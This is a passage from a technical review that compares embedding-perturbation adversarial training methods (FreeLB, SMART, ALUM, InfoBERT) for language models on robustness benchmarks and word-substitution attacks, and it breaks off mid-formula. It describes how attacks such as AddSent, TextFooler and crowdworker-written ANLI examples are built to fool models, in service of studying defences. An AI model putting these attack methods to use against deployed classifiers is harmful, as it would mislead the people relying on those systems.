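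Each adversarial training step starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, takes one ascent step of size 0.001, and clips every entry of the perturbation to a maximum of 0.00001. The model then trains on the ordinary loss plus α times the penalty. Liu and colleagues accepted a rough, single-step estimate of the worst perturbation because more steps would require more computation.

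ALUM's published algorithm multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, without first dividing the gradient by its largest entry as SMART does. This could mislead an implementer, because the gradient of this penalty is zero at the original embeddings and very small nearby, where the noise puts the starting point. Unless the model's predictions are extremely sensitive there, the raw step will barely move the perturbation, and ALUM will train on little more than random noise. Dividing as SMART does would be safer.

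To save time, ALUM begins with ordinary training and adds the penalty later. According to Liu and colleagues, this schedule also made SMART's proximal term largely unnecessary. They trained BERT-base for a million steps and used the penalty only in the last 500,000. The run took ten days on a machine with 16 GPUs. They also continued pre-training RoBERTa for 100,000 steps, which took seven days on two such machines.

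Most of the reported results for ALUM come from adversarial pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning. They support perturbing embeddings in general but are weak evidence about adversarial fine-tuning. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used perturbations in both stages, and those models scored highest.

### InfoBERT: limiting what the model takes from each word

InfoBERT starts from attacks on text, especially word substitution. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on the details that such attacks change. Their objective is

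$$\max\;\Big[\,I(Y;T)\;-\;\beta n\sum_{i} I(X_i;T_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{k\in S} I(Z;T_k)\Big]$$

I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is zero when A and B are unrelated. Xᵢ is the token at position i, Tᵢ is its vector after the embedding layer, and Y is the label. Z is the final-layer vector at the front marker, which represents the whole text. n is the number of tokens in the text, and S is the set of positions of the "anchored" words that InfoBERT selects.

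These quantities are intractable to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of entries, so InfoBERT replaces each one with a quantity that is easier to compute. For the first term, I(Y; T), it maximises a lower bound, which amounts to minimising the ordinary loss on the labels.

**The information bottleneck.** The second term discourages the model from storing more about each word than the task requires. Wang and colleagues treat each word's vector as if Gaussian noise of fixed strength had blurred it. The penalty then becomes a matter of distances:

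$$\beta\,c\sum_{k}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\|t_j-t_k\|_2^2-\|t'_k-t_k\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the noise, and t′ₖ is a blurred version of the word vector tₖ. When word vectors are far apart, even a blurred vector can still be matched to its word. Minimising the penalty pulls the vectors together, so replacing one word with another should move the input less. The loss on the labels keeps them from merging completely. Wang and colleagues also allow t′ₖ to equal tₖ, in which case the penalty depends only on the distances between words.

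InfoBERT also trained a separate network to estimate the noise, but this lowered BERT-large's MNLI accuracy from 86.7% to 83.1%, compared with 85.9% for fixed noise. The best weight β was 0.05 for RoBERTa and 0.001 for BERT on inference tasks like MNLI. For question answering it was only 0.00005, probably because the model needs details of individual words to find the exact answer in a passage.

Wang and colleagues support this term with a theorem that bounds the gap between performance on ordinary and adversarial text. The bound shrinks as the mutual information between words and vectors falls. But the bound contains a constant that remains even when the mutual information is zero, so the theorem gives a reason to expect some benefit but doesn't guarantee a small gap.

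**The anchored features.** The third term ties the representation of the whole text to words that are informative but hard to exploit. It uses a gradient to find them:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector in the unperturbed text, and take its length.
2. Rank the words from the smallest gradient to the largest.
3. Keep the words ranked between 50% and 90% of the way up the list. For question answering, keep those between 75% and 95%.
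4. Train a small scoring network to tell the kept words from the discarded ones, given the vector for the whole text. Its success provides an estimate of the mutual information, which the main model tries to raise.

In a ten-word text, the 50% to 90% range drops the four least sensitive words, which tend to be function words and punctuation, and the most sensitive word, which Wang and colleagues regard as the easiest target for an attacker. It keeps the five words in between. In a sentence about two women playing cards near a pile of poker chips, the anchored words included "Two" and "playing".

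The estimate in step 4 is known as InfoNCE:

$$\hat{I}(T_i;Z)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[g_\omega(t_i,z)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\Big[\log\sum_{t'}e^{g_\omega(t',z)}\Big]\Big]$$

The scoring network g_ω has two layers with 300 hidden units. The outer average runs over anchored words and the inner one over discarded words t′. The estimate rises when g_ω gives high scores to anchored words paired with the text's vector z and low scores to discarded words. The weight α is 0.005.

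This ranking treats the most sensitive word as dispensable, which is not always correct. In "Perfect performance by the actor", the word "perfect" presumably has the largest gradient and also expresses the whole opinion. InfoBERT would discard it as an anchor and treat it as a negative example. The label loss would still encourage the model to use the word, so the two loss terms would conflict. Wang and colleagues tested InfoBERT on inference and question answering, where the evidence for an answer is usually spread over several words.

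**InfoBERT with and without FreeLB.** Standard InfoBERT uses the gradient only to rank words, not to perturb them, so it is not embedding-space adversarial training. The exception is when the blurred vector t′ₖ is itself adversarial, which Wang and colleagues also permit. Their adversarial version runs FreeLB inside InfoBERT, with three steps, a radius of 0.2 or 0.3, a step size of 0.04 or 0.1, and starting noise of size 0.1 or zero. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) instead combines InfoBERT with FreeLB++, which uses more steps and a larger radius. A result reported for "InfoBERT" may come from any of these versions.

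### Training costs and settings compared

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, an ordinary update takes as much compute as three forward passes, and a SMART update with one ascent step takes as much as six. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) also reports that one-step virtual adversarial training takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training. FreeLB makes K full passes, so its usual two or three steps double or triple the compute.

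Each adversarial step in the one-step methods takes somewhat more than twice the compute of an ordinary step. Liu and colleagues count two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass for ALUM, which brings the total to seven units, or 2.3 times an ordinary step. By that count, half a million ordinary steps and half a million adversarial ones take as much compute as 1.67 million ordinary steps. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to roughly match ALUM's training time, and ALUM still scored higher. SMART needs one more forward pass than ALUM, through the averaged model, for a total of eight units. It also keeps a second copy of the parameters in memory.

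Wang and colleagues report that InfoBERT without FreeLB takes a third to a half less time than FreeLB. If FreeLB uses three steps, that is 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues' method, R3F, needs even less compute. It keeps SMART's divergence but replaces the ascent step with random noise, so an update takes four units of compute instead of three.

The costs in the table are relative to an ordinary training step, and "Frobenius" refers to the size of the whole grid of shifts.

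| | FreeLB | SMART | ALUM | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is perturbed** | Token embeddings in fine-tuning | Token embeddings in fine-tuning | Token embeddings in pre-training, fine-tuning or both | Nothing in the standard form; token embeddings with FreeLB |
| **Norm** | Frobenius | Largest single entry | Largest single entry | Frobenius, with FreeLB |
| **Radius** | 0.15–0.6 (0.01 on WNLI) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.2 or 0.3, with FreeLB |
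| **Ascent steps** | 2–3, the last without effect | 1 | 1 | 3, with FreeLB |
| **Adversarial loss** | On labels | On predictions | On predictions | On labels, with FreeLB |
| **Cost** | 2–3 times | 2–2.7 times | About 2.3 times | About 1.5–2 times without FreeLB |
| **Main aim** | Accuracy on ordinary text | Less overfitting in fine-tuning | Accuracy and robustness | Robustness to text attacks |

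## The view that embedding perturbation makes models robust

The case for robustness is that a model that resists a stronger adversary should also resist a weaker one. An attacker who edits text can only swap one row of the embedding table for another. An adversary who works on embeddings can reach those rows and any point between them, which is why Zhu and colleagues call their adversary the stronger of the two.

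For a single text with correct label y, let S be the set of embedding grids that an attacker can reach with feasible edits, and let B be the perturbation ball. The argument is then

$$S\subseteq B\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\max_{X'\in S}L\big(f_\theta(X'),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{X'\in B}L\big(f_\theta(X'),y\big)$$

If a model's loss is low everywhere in a ball around a text's embeddings, it is also low for every text edit inside that ball, because the largest loss in a set is at least as large as the largest loss in any part of it. But an adversary with a radius limit is stronger than a discrete text attack only if the ball contains the attack's edits. Training must also lower the true maximum loss over the ball on unseen texts, even though the search for perturbations runs for only two or three steps on the training texts.

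In *InfoBERT*, Wang and colleagues define an adversarial text as one that a human labels the same as the original, that the model now gets wrong, and in which no word's embedding has moved by more than ε. Every attack therefore falls within ε by definition. They justify the limit by noting that most word-level attacks already restrict substitutes by distance in an embedding space. But TextFooler measures that distance in a separate set of word vectors, not in the embedding table that training perturbs.

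Zhu and colleagues compare the two adversaries mainly to explain why they did not need to construct real adversarial sentences. Liu and colleagues go further and present ALUM's results on adversarial data as evidence of robustness. Wang and colleagues do the same for InfoBERT, and the *SMART* paper does so for its own method.

### FreeLB's loss-increase test

Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether training lowers the worst-case loss near unseen texts. For each text, they measured

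$$\Delta L_{\max}(X,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)-L\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)$$

which is the most that any perturbation in the ball can raise the loss. They searched for it with 2,000 steps of PGD. A search this long matters because a model trained against two or three steps may only have learned to defeat short searches. In a preliminary check, searches from 100 random starting points ended at almost the same value, so the 2,000-step search probably comes close to the true maximum.

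They used only texts that every compared model classified correctly, and set the radius separately for each text. They began slightly above the training radius and shrank it until the FreeLB model classified the text correctly even after the full search. The table gives the median increase in loss for RoBERTa-large, in units of 0.0001. MRPC is a GLUE task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

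| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.1 | 6.1 | 102 |
| PGD | 4.7 | 128.2 | 57 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 1.4 | 36 |

Choosing the radius this way favours FreeLB, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with radii chosen to suit the PGD model. FreeLB still had the smallest median on all three tasks, at 2.6, 1.3 and 36. So its training carries over to unseen texts and to a much more thorough search than the one it trained against.

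However, the medians show FreeLB improving on a model that was already safe for the typical text. On RTE, the ordinary model's median loss before any perturbation was 0.00045. Adding 0.00051 brings it to about 0.001, which still gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%.

The evidence is weaker for the exceptions, which are the texts an attacker would care about. On RTE, the standard deviation of the loss increase was about 1.5 for ordinary training, thousands of times the median. For FreeLB it was 0.16 at its own radii, which by construction allow no wrong answers, but 1.1 at the radii chosen for PGD. RTE has two labels, so the model answers wrongly once the loss passes 0.69. If every increase had stayed below that level, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.35. The search must therefore have fooled the FreeLB model on some texts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

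### Results on ANLI

That test did not involve editing any words. For evidence about text, the papers on SMART, ALUM and InfoBERT report results on benchmarks that people or programs built to make language models fail. All three use ANLI, a natural language inference test in which a model reads a passage and judges whether a second statement, the hypothesis, is true, false or neither.

To build the dataset in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that fits the label but fools the model. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. Other workers then checked that the label was right. One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The crowdworker wrote that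 melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model wrongly labeled this true.

Writers in the first round tried to fool BERT-large. In the second and third rounds, they tried to fool groups of RoBERTa models that were also trained on examples from the earlier rounds. The test set has 1,000 examples from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third, split equally among three labels, so random guessing would score 33%.

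The table shows test accuracy for RoBERTa-large. In all but the last column, the training data included ANLI's training examples and three ordinary datasets. In the last column, the models trained only on SNLI and MNLI, two ordinary inference datasets.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Whole test set | Whole test set, no ANLI training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
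| FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 34.4 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 | not reported |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 | not reported |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 | 36.2 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.3 | 36.2 |

Liu and colleagues report a much larger gain for ALUM than this table implies, from 49.7 to 57.0. They list 49.7 as RoBERTa's test score and 53.7 as its development score, but both are test scores in Nie and colleagues' paper. The 53.7 is for the whole test set, and the 49.7 is for the part by writers whose work never appears in the training data. ALUM's 57.0 is for the whole test set, so the comparable gain is 3.3 points, not 7.3. *SMART* similarly claims a gain of 7.4 points on the test set in its text, but its table shows a rise from 53.7 to 57.1, or 3.4 points.

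Even 53.7 looks too low. Weighting RoBERTa's three round scores by the number of examples in each round gives 55.0. The same calculation reproduces the reported total for every other row to within a tenth of a point, so the error is probably in this total. Against a baseline of 55.0, the gains are 1.2 points for FreeLB, 2.0 for ALUM, 2.1 for SMART, and 2.3 or 3.3 for InfoBERT. With 3,200 test examples, chance can easily produce a difference of about a point between two models, so it could account for FreeLB's gain, and the ranking of the methods means little.

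Two other comparisons are more favourable. When ANLI's examples were the only training data, SMART raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%, though some of that gain may come from its proximal term, which involves no perturbation. ALUM raised BERT-base's accuracy from 47.8% to 50.1%, and the baseline BERT had trained for about as long. However, ALUM applied its perturbations during pre-training and then used ordinary fine-tuning.

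The last column of the table comes closest to testing an attack that the defender did not foresee. FreeLB gained 1.2 points there, and InfoBERT gained 3.0 whether or not it used FreeLB. Both gains are modest next to the variation between ordinary training runs. Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on SNLI and MNLI and got 31.1%, compared with Wang and colleagues' 33.2%. The difference was far greater for BERT-large. The model that the first-round writers attacked scores zero on that round because the test set contains only examples that fooled it. Wang and colleagues' BERT-large scored 21.8% with ordinary training on the same two datasets, and 22.2% with FreeLB added. Much of the weakness that the writers found was specific to the model they attacked, and training another model removed more of it than FreeLB did.

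Training on examples of the attack helped far more than perturbing embeddings. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same number of ANLI examples, its accuracy on ANLI's third-round development set rose from 27.1% to 42.0%.

### Results on Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag

SQuAD is a reading test in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made it harder by adding a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps:

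1. **Alter the question.** Replace nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. **Invent an answer** of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. **Combine them into a statement:** "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
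4. **Have people correct it.** Crowdworkers fix the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer. The attack then runs the model on each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

A variant called AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model. Across 16 systems that predate BERT, AddSent cut the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on AddOneSent.

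The F1 scores below are for RoBERTa-large after training on ordinary SQuAD.

| Training | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| FreeLB | 93.8 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| ALUM | not reported | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 93.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 93.7 | 78.0 | 83.6 |

FreeLB's result on AddSent is some of the better evidence for this view. FreeLB closed about 13% of the gap to a perfect score on AddSent but only 5% on ordinary SQuAD, so better performance on ordinary questions doesn't fully explain the improvement. But InfoBERT without embedding perturbation had the highest scores, and adding FreeLB slightly lowered both of its adversarial scores.

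Other experiments do not show the same pattern. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-large with one-step perturbations of its embeddings, using both the labelled and the virtual form of the loss. The F1 score rose from 61.0 to 63.5 on AddSent, from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent and from 91.4 to 92.4 on ordinary SQuAD. These gains closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions, but only 5% to 6% on the adversarial ones. They attribute the adversarial gains largely to better ordinary performance and conclude that the method helps little as a defence. ALUM's results for BERT-base fall in between. Compared with a BERT trained for about as long, ALUM closed 10% of the gap on AddSent and 12% on both AddOneSent and ordinary SQuAD. A general improvement in reading would produce the same result.

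In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a description of everyday events. The wrong endings are machine-written, and the dataset's builders selected them by adversarial filtering, which they had introduced for an earlier dataset, *SWAG* (2018). In that procedure, classifiers learn to tell real endings from generated ones, and wrong endings that are too easy to spot are repeatedly replaced. During SWAG's filtering, the classifiers' accuracy dropped from 60% to nearly chance. *HellaSwag* (2019) repeated the process with much stronger models for both writing and detecting the wrong endings.

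Of the four methods' papers, only ALUM's reports results on HellaSwag. RoBERTa-large scored 85.2% on the test set with ordinary training and 85.6% with ALUM. On the development set, ALUM raised the score from 85.0% to 86.2%, and the score reached 86.9% when Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with SMART. BERT-base gained more, rising from 40.3% with longer ordinary training to 44.0% with ALUM. These are respectable gains in common-sense reasoning, but nobody attacked the models in this test. HellaSwag's adversarial filtering was finished before ALUM existed and was designed to remove clues that gave away the wrong endings.

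### New text and edited text

The argument from the stronger adversary concerns small changes to a text that the model already classifies correctly, and none of these three benchmarks contains such changes. ANLI's hypotheses and HellaSwag's endings are new text, so there is no original from which to measure a perturbation or calculate an attack success rate. AddSent starts from an original but adds a sentence, and each new token adds a row to the grid of embeddings. The perturbation δ has the same shape as the original grid, so no ball of any radius around the original contains the longer text.

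AddSent also exploits overstability, a model's failure to respond to differences that matter. Jia and Liang distinguish this from oversensitivity, where a model changes its answer because of differences that don't matter. A model misled by the sentence about NBC has treated "NBC" and "foreign" as if they were "ABC" and "domestic". Embedding perturbation addresses oversensitivity by training a model to give the same output when embeddings shift slightly. This should do nothing for overstability and might make it worse. FreeLB raised scores on AddSent anyway, so it must have helped in some way other than by covering the attack with its perturbations.

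Better generalisation is the obvious candidate explanation. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that researchers often use ANLI to test whether inference models generalise beyond the kind of data they trained on. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats adversarial robustness and generalisation to new domains as separate lines of research, with a gap between them. *SMART* uses "robustness" even more loosely, applying it to higher accuracy on examples whose human annotators disagreed about the label.

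Some of the gain on ANLI may not reflect better inference. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, without the passages needed to judge them. It scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, within three points of the full model on both. They take this as a sign of how hard the test is, but it also means that many answers can be predicted from the wording of the hypothesis. FreeLB's gains on those rounds, 1.6 and 2.4 points, are small enough to come from learning such cues a little better.

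### The value of better answers to hostile text

A defender of the view can accept all of this and reply that the distinction matters little in practice. Real attackers have no reason to restrict themselves to synonyms, and a defence against word substitution alone would leave users exposed to a misleading sentence at the end of a paragraph. The people who wrote ANLI's examples were likewise free to use whatever worked. If perturbing embeddings helps a model answer hostile questions correctly, its users benefit, whether or not the improvement comes from robustness within the perturbation ball.

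This reply is fair, but it supports a weaker claim than the original one. A model that resisted every perturbation in a ball would withstand any attack inside it. Better generalisation doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker can look for the questions that the improved model still gets wrong. On ANLI, even the best model in the table fails on more than 40% of the test set.

ANLI's test set can't measure resistance to that kind of search, because its examples were written to fool other models and then transferred to these. The writers never saw the answers of a model trained with FreeLB, SMART, ALUM or InfoBERT. AddSent is a partial exception, since it picks the most damaging sentence for each model, but only from five candidates at most. Wang and colleagues also tested InfoBERT and FreeLB on texts edited by TextFooler, which is a more direct test of resistance to word substitution.

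Nie and colleagues' procedure would be a better test of the reply. In the first round, 18.3% of the hypotheses people wrote led to confirmed errors by BERT. In the second round, the target was RoBERTa, which had also trained on the first round's examples, and the figure fell to 8.1% even though writers had twice as many tries. Repeating the procedure with an ordinary RoBERTa and one fine-tuned with embedding perturbation would show whether people find the second one harder to fool. None of the four papers includes this comparison.

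## The view that it improves accuracy and not robustness

Sceptics accept that perturbing embeddings makes models more accurate, but doubt that it makes them harder to fool with edited text. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) objects that earlier work on embedding perturbation either ignored robustness or tested it only on ANLI, without considering actual attacks. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, describe a "common belief" that embedding perturbation protects models less than training on adversarial text does.

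In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained the same model in several ways and attacked every version. They concluded that embedding perturbation gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews and the least robustness.

### Eight versions of BERT under four attacks

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, using the long IMDB reviews and the short Rotten Tomatoes snippets. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with seven alternatives:

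- Two methods perturb embeddings, with three gradient steps and a radius of 0.003. PGD training adds the loss on the correct label at the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. LDS (local distribution smoothness) instead penalises changes in the model's prediction, as SMART and ALUM do.
- Three methods train on text that an attack has altered by substituting words. One uses BERT-Attack. The other two use A2T and A2T-MLM, fast attacks that Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed for training. A2T takes synonyms from word vectors, and A2T-MLM takes words that BERT predicts from the context.
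- Two methods add new training text without attacking the model. Back-translation translates each review into another language and back. SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps.

They then attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. BAE replaces words with BERT's suggestions. PSO picks substitutes that share units of meaning with the original word, and uses particle swarm optimisation to search through combinations of them.

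The table shows attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. The word-substitution column gives the range across the three methods.

| Reviews | Attack | Ordinary | PGD | LDS | Word substitution | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 80.6 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 65.3–86.5 | 45.9 |
| IMDB | A2T | 59.5 | 43.0 | 56.9 | 43.7–51.1 | 36.4 |
| IMDB | BAE | 68.8 | 61.0 | 66.5 | 52.5–65.0 | 41.4 |
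| IMDB | PSO | 46.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 30.2–35.4 | 42.8 |
| IMDB | **Average** | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 49.2–59.5 | 41.6 |
| Snippets | TextFooler | 82.1 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 77.9–79.7 | 72.8 |
| Snippets | A2T | 33.8 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 26.5–30.8 | 30.4 |
| Snippets | BAE | 52.1 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 44.0–45.5 | 47.1 |
| Snippets | PSO | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 72.7–75.0 | 75.6 |
| Snippets | **Average** | 62.0 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 56.1–57.2 | 56.5 |

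The IMDB results are the sceptics' best evidence. PGD training slightly raised accuracy on ordinary reviews, but TextFooler succeeded more often. Together, these two figures imply that accuracy under TextFooler fell from about 18% to 5%. On the snippets, PGD training did no harm on average, but it helped much less than word substitution.

Altinisik and colleagues attribute the advantage of word substitution to the fact that both the training and the attacks change words, but that can't be the whole explanation. The A2T attack succeeded against 51.1% of IMDB reviews when the model had trained on A2T substitutions, and against only 43.0% after PGD training. Back-translation, which involves no attack, had the best average on IMDB.

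The averages also hide a large difference between two similar attacks, TextFooler and A2T. Both take synonyms from word vectors, but on IMDB PGD training raised TextFooler's success rate by 14 points and cut A2T's by 16.5. TextFooler ranks words by the effect of deleting them, while A2T saves time by ranking them with the gradient of the loss at each word's embedding. PGD training teaches the model to withstand perturbations that follow this same gradient, so it may have made the gradient a poor guide to the vulnerable words without making those words any less vulnerable. If so, the gain against A2T is partly illusory, because an attacker could switch to TextFooler. This explanation is only plausible, because the attacks also use different checks on meaning.

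### A small radius and unstable results

A radius of 0.003 is a fiftieth of the smallest radius FreeLB used on its main tasks and is closer to the size of SMART's perturbations, so the experiment is better evidence about SMART than about FreeLB. Altinisik and colleagues describe their two methods as a lower bound on what improved variants could achieve. Other teams have had different results with larger perturbations.

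The perturbations may not have been so small. Altinisik and colleagues give 0.003 as a limit on the L2 norm, but also say their procedure clips the perturbation to within ±ε. If it clipped each entry separately, the L2 norm for a 30-token snippet could reach about 0.46, well within FreeLB's range. If 0.003 limits the whole perturbation, the perturbed copy of a review is almost identical to the original, and it is hard to see how training on it could change success rates by 14 to 20 points. Variation between training runs might account for some of that change.

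Yoo and Qi's results suggest that such variation, or differences in set-up, can be large. In their experiments, training on A2T cut the A2T attack's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 12.7%. Altinisik and colleagues found a drop from 59.5% to only 51.1%. The TextFooler results on IMDB are stranger still:

| Training | Yoo and Qi | Altinisik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 80.6% |
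| A2T | 66.0% | 86.5% |
| A2T-MLM | 88.2% | 65.3% |

The last two rows are nearly the reverse of each other, so one team may have swapped its labels. Whatever the cause, the results for the same training method differ by 20 points, which is more than the 14-point harm from PGD training measured with TextFooler.

All these results come from one model on one kind of task. Altinisik and colleagues call the model "BERT-small" when they discuss their limitations, though its accuracy is close to what Yoo and Qi got with BERT.

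### Other direct attacks on the same methods

Zhu, Gu and colleagues ran FreeLB, InfoBERT and TAVAT with the settings from their original papers. TAVAT, or token-aware virtual adversarial training, adjusts the perturbation for each token separately. They attacked BERT-base and allowed the attacker to change at most 15% of the words on SST-2 and 10% on IMDB. "Adversarial text" in the table means adding successful word substitutions to the training data.

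| Training | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: TextBugger | SST-2: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Adversarial text | 48.7 | 53.9 | 54.8 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 59.1 |
| FreeLB | 53.7 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| InfoBERT | 54.8 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 63.9 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| TAVAT | 56.3 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 46.9 | 55.2 |

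The three embedding methods lowered the attack success rate in all 18 comparisons with ordinary training. FreeLB also beat training on adversarial text in four of the six columns. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that embedding perturbation gives no robustness. But the protection is weak, since the attack still worked 46.9% of the time in the best case.

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng et al., 2024) also found no general advantage for word substitution. On the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, TextFooler succeeded against ordinary BERT 84.0% of the time and against A2T-trained BERT 84.1% of the time. Adding TextFooler's own outputs to the training data raised its success rate to 86.2%. InfoBERT, run with 15 gradient steps instead of the usual three, lowered the rate to 76.3%, but accuracy on unattacked snippets fell from 86.0% to 82.6%. Here embedding perturbation improved robustness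 but lowered accuracy, the reverse of what the sceptics claim. These figures come from one training run per method and 500 attacked texts. The improvement also depended on the attack, since TextBugger still succeeded against InfoBERT 91.8% of the time.

### Training time

Embedding perturbation was much cheaper than word substitution in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments. These are the times for four epochs, or passes through the training data:

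| Training | IMDB (minutes) | Snippets (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 38 |
| SSMBA | 113 | 46 |
| PGD | 158 | 69 |
| LDS | 163 | 64 |
| Back-translation | 211 | 66 |
| Word substitution | 1,494–1,601 | 449–505 |

PGD training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, although Altinisik and colleagues mention 1.5 times in their text. Their algorithm implies an even longer time, because each update needs five forward and backward passes: three for the ascent steps, one on the original embeddings and one on the perturbed ones. Word substitution took 12 to 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning because the attack searches through many versions of each review.

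Embedding-space training can also be slower than training on text attacks. Formento and colleagues measured about 9 times the ordinary training time for A2T, which attacks text, and 15 times for InfoBERT, which perturbs embeddings. Their InfoBERT took many more gradient steps, and A2T attacked only about a fifth of the training texts in each epoch. On IMDB, back-translation looks like a better tradeoff than PGD training. It took a third longer, but its average attack success rate was 25 points lower.

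### Robust overfitting

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that robustness inside the perturbation ball carries over poorly to unseen texts. This weakens the argument that embedding perturbation should at least make a model robust inside the ball, even if some text edits fall outside it.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 with FreeLB, InfoBERT and TAVAT for 100 epochs, taking ten ascent steps of size 0.01 for each perturbation. The nominal radius was 1, but this limit had little effect. In FreeLB, a perturbation that starts at size 0.02 can reach at most 0.12 after ten of these steps. After training, they ran a ten-step PGD attack on the embeddings of test texts.

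For all three methods, the loss on perturbed training texts fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising. This is robust overfitting, in which a model learns to resist perturbations of its training texts but gets worse at resisting perturbations of new texts. It started almost immediately here, whereas in image recognition it typically starts when the learning rate drops partway through training.

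Zhu and Rao attribute the lack of robustness to memorisation, meaning that the models learned to resist perturbations of the size used in training, on the texts they were trained on. To check, they attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. Models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified nearly all of them correctly, but accuracy on the same texts fell sharply when the attack took more than ten steps and so moved the embeddings further than training had.

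Research on images makes this explanation plausible. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes experiments in which networks memorised adversarial examples even when the labels were completely random. Another survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), links robust overfitting to labels that assign full confidence to one answer, even though less confidence would be appropriate for some adversarial examples.

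However, a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. If the probability the model gives the correct label falls from 40% to 1%, the loss rises from 0.92 to 4.6, but the answer was already wrong. In shorter runs with FreeLB, accuracy on perturbed test texts stayed between roughly 76% and 84% while the loss rose. Zhu and Rao also don't plot ordinary BERT under the same attack, so their finding is compatible with FreeLB's own loss-increase test, in which FreeLB typically had a lower worst-case loss on unseen texts than ordinary fine-tuning.

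### Flooding as a remedy

Zhu and Rao first tried two standard ways to limit overfitting, dropout and weight decay. Raising the dropout rate to between 0.2 and 0.4 lowered the test loss under PGD, but the loss still rose from epoch to epoch. Rates of 0.7 or more stopped the rise but left the model with poor accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, did not stop the rise at any strength they tried.

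Flooding worked better. It replaces the training loss J₀ with

$$J=|J_0-b|+b$$

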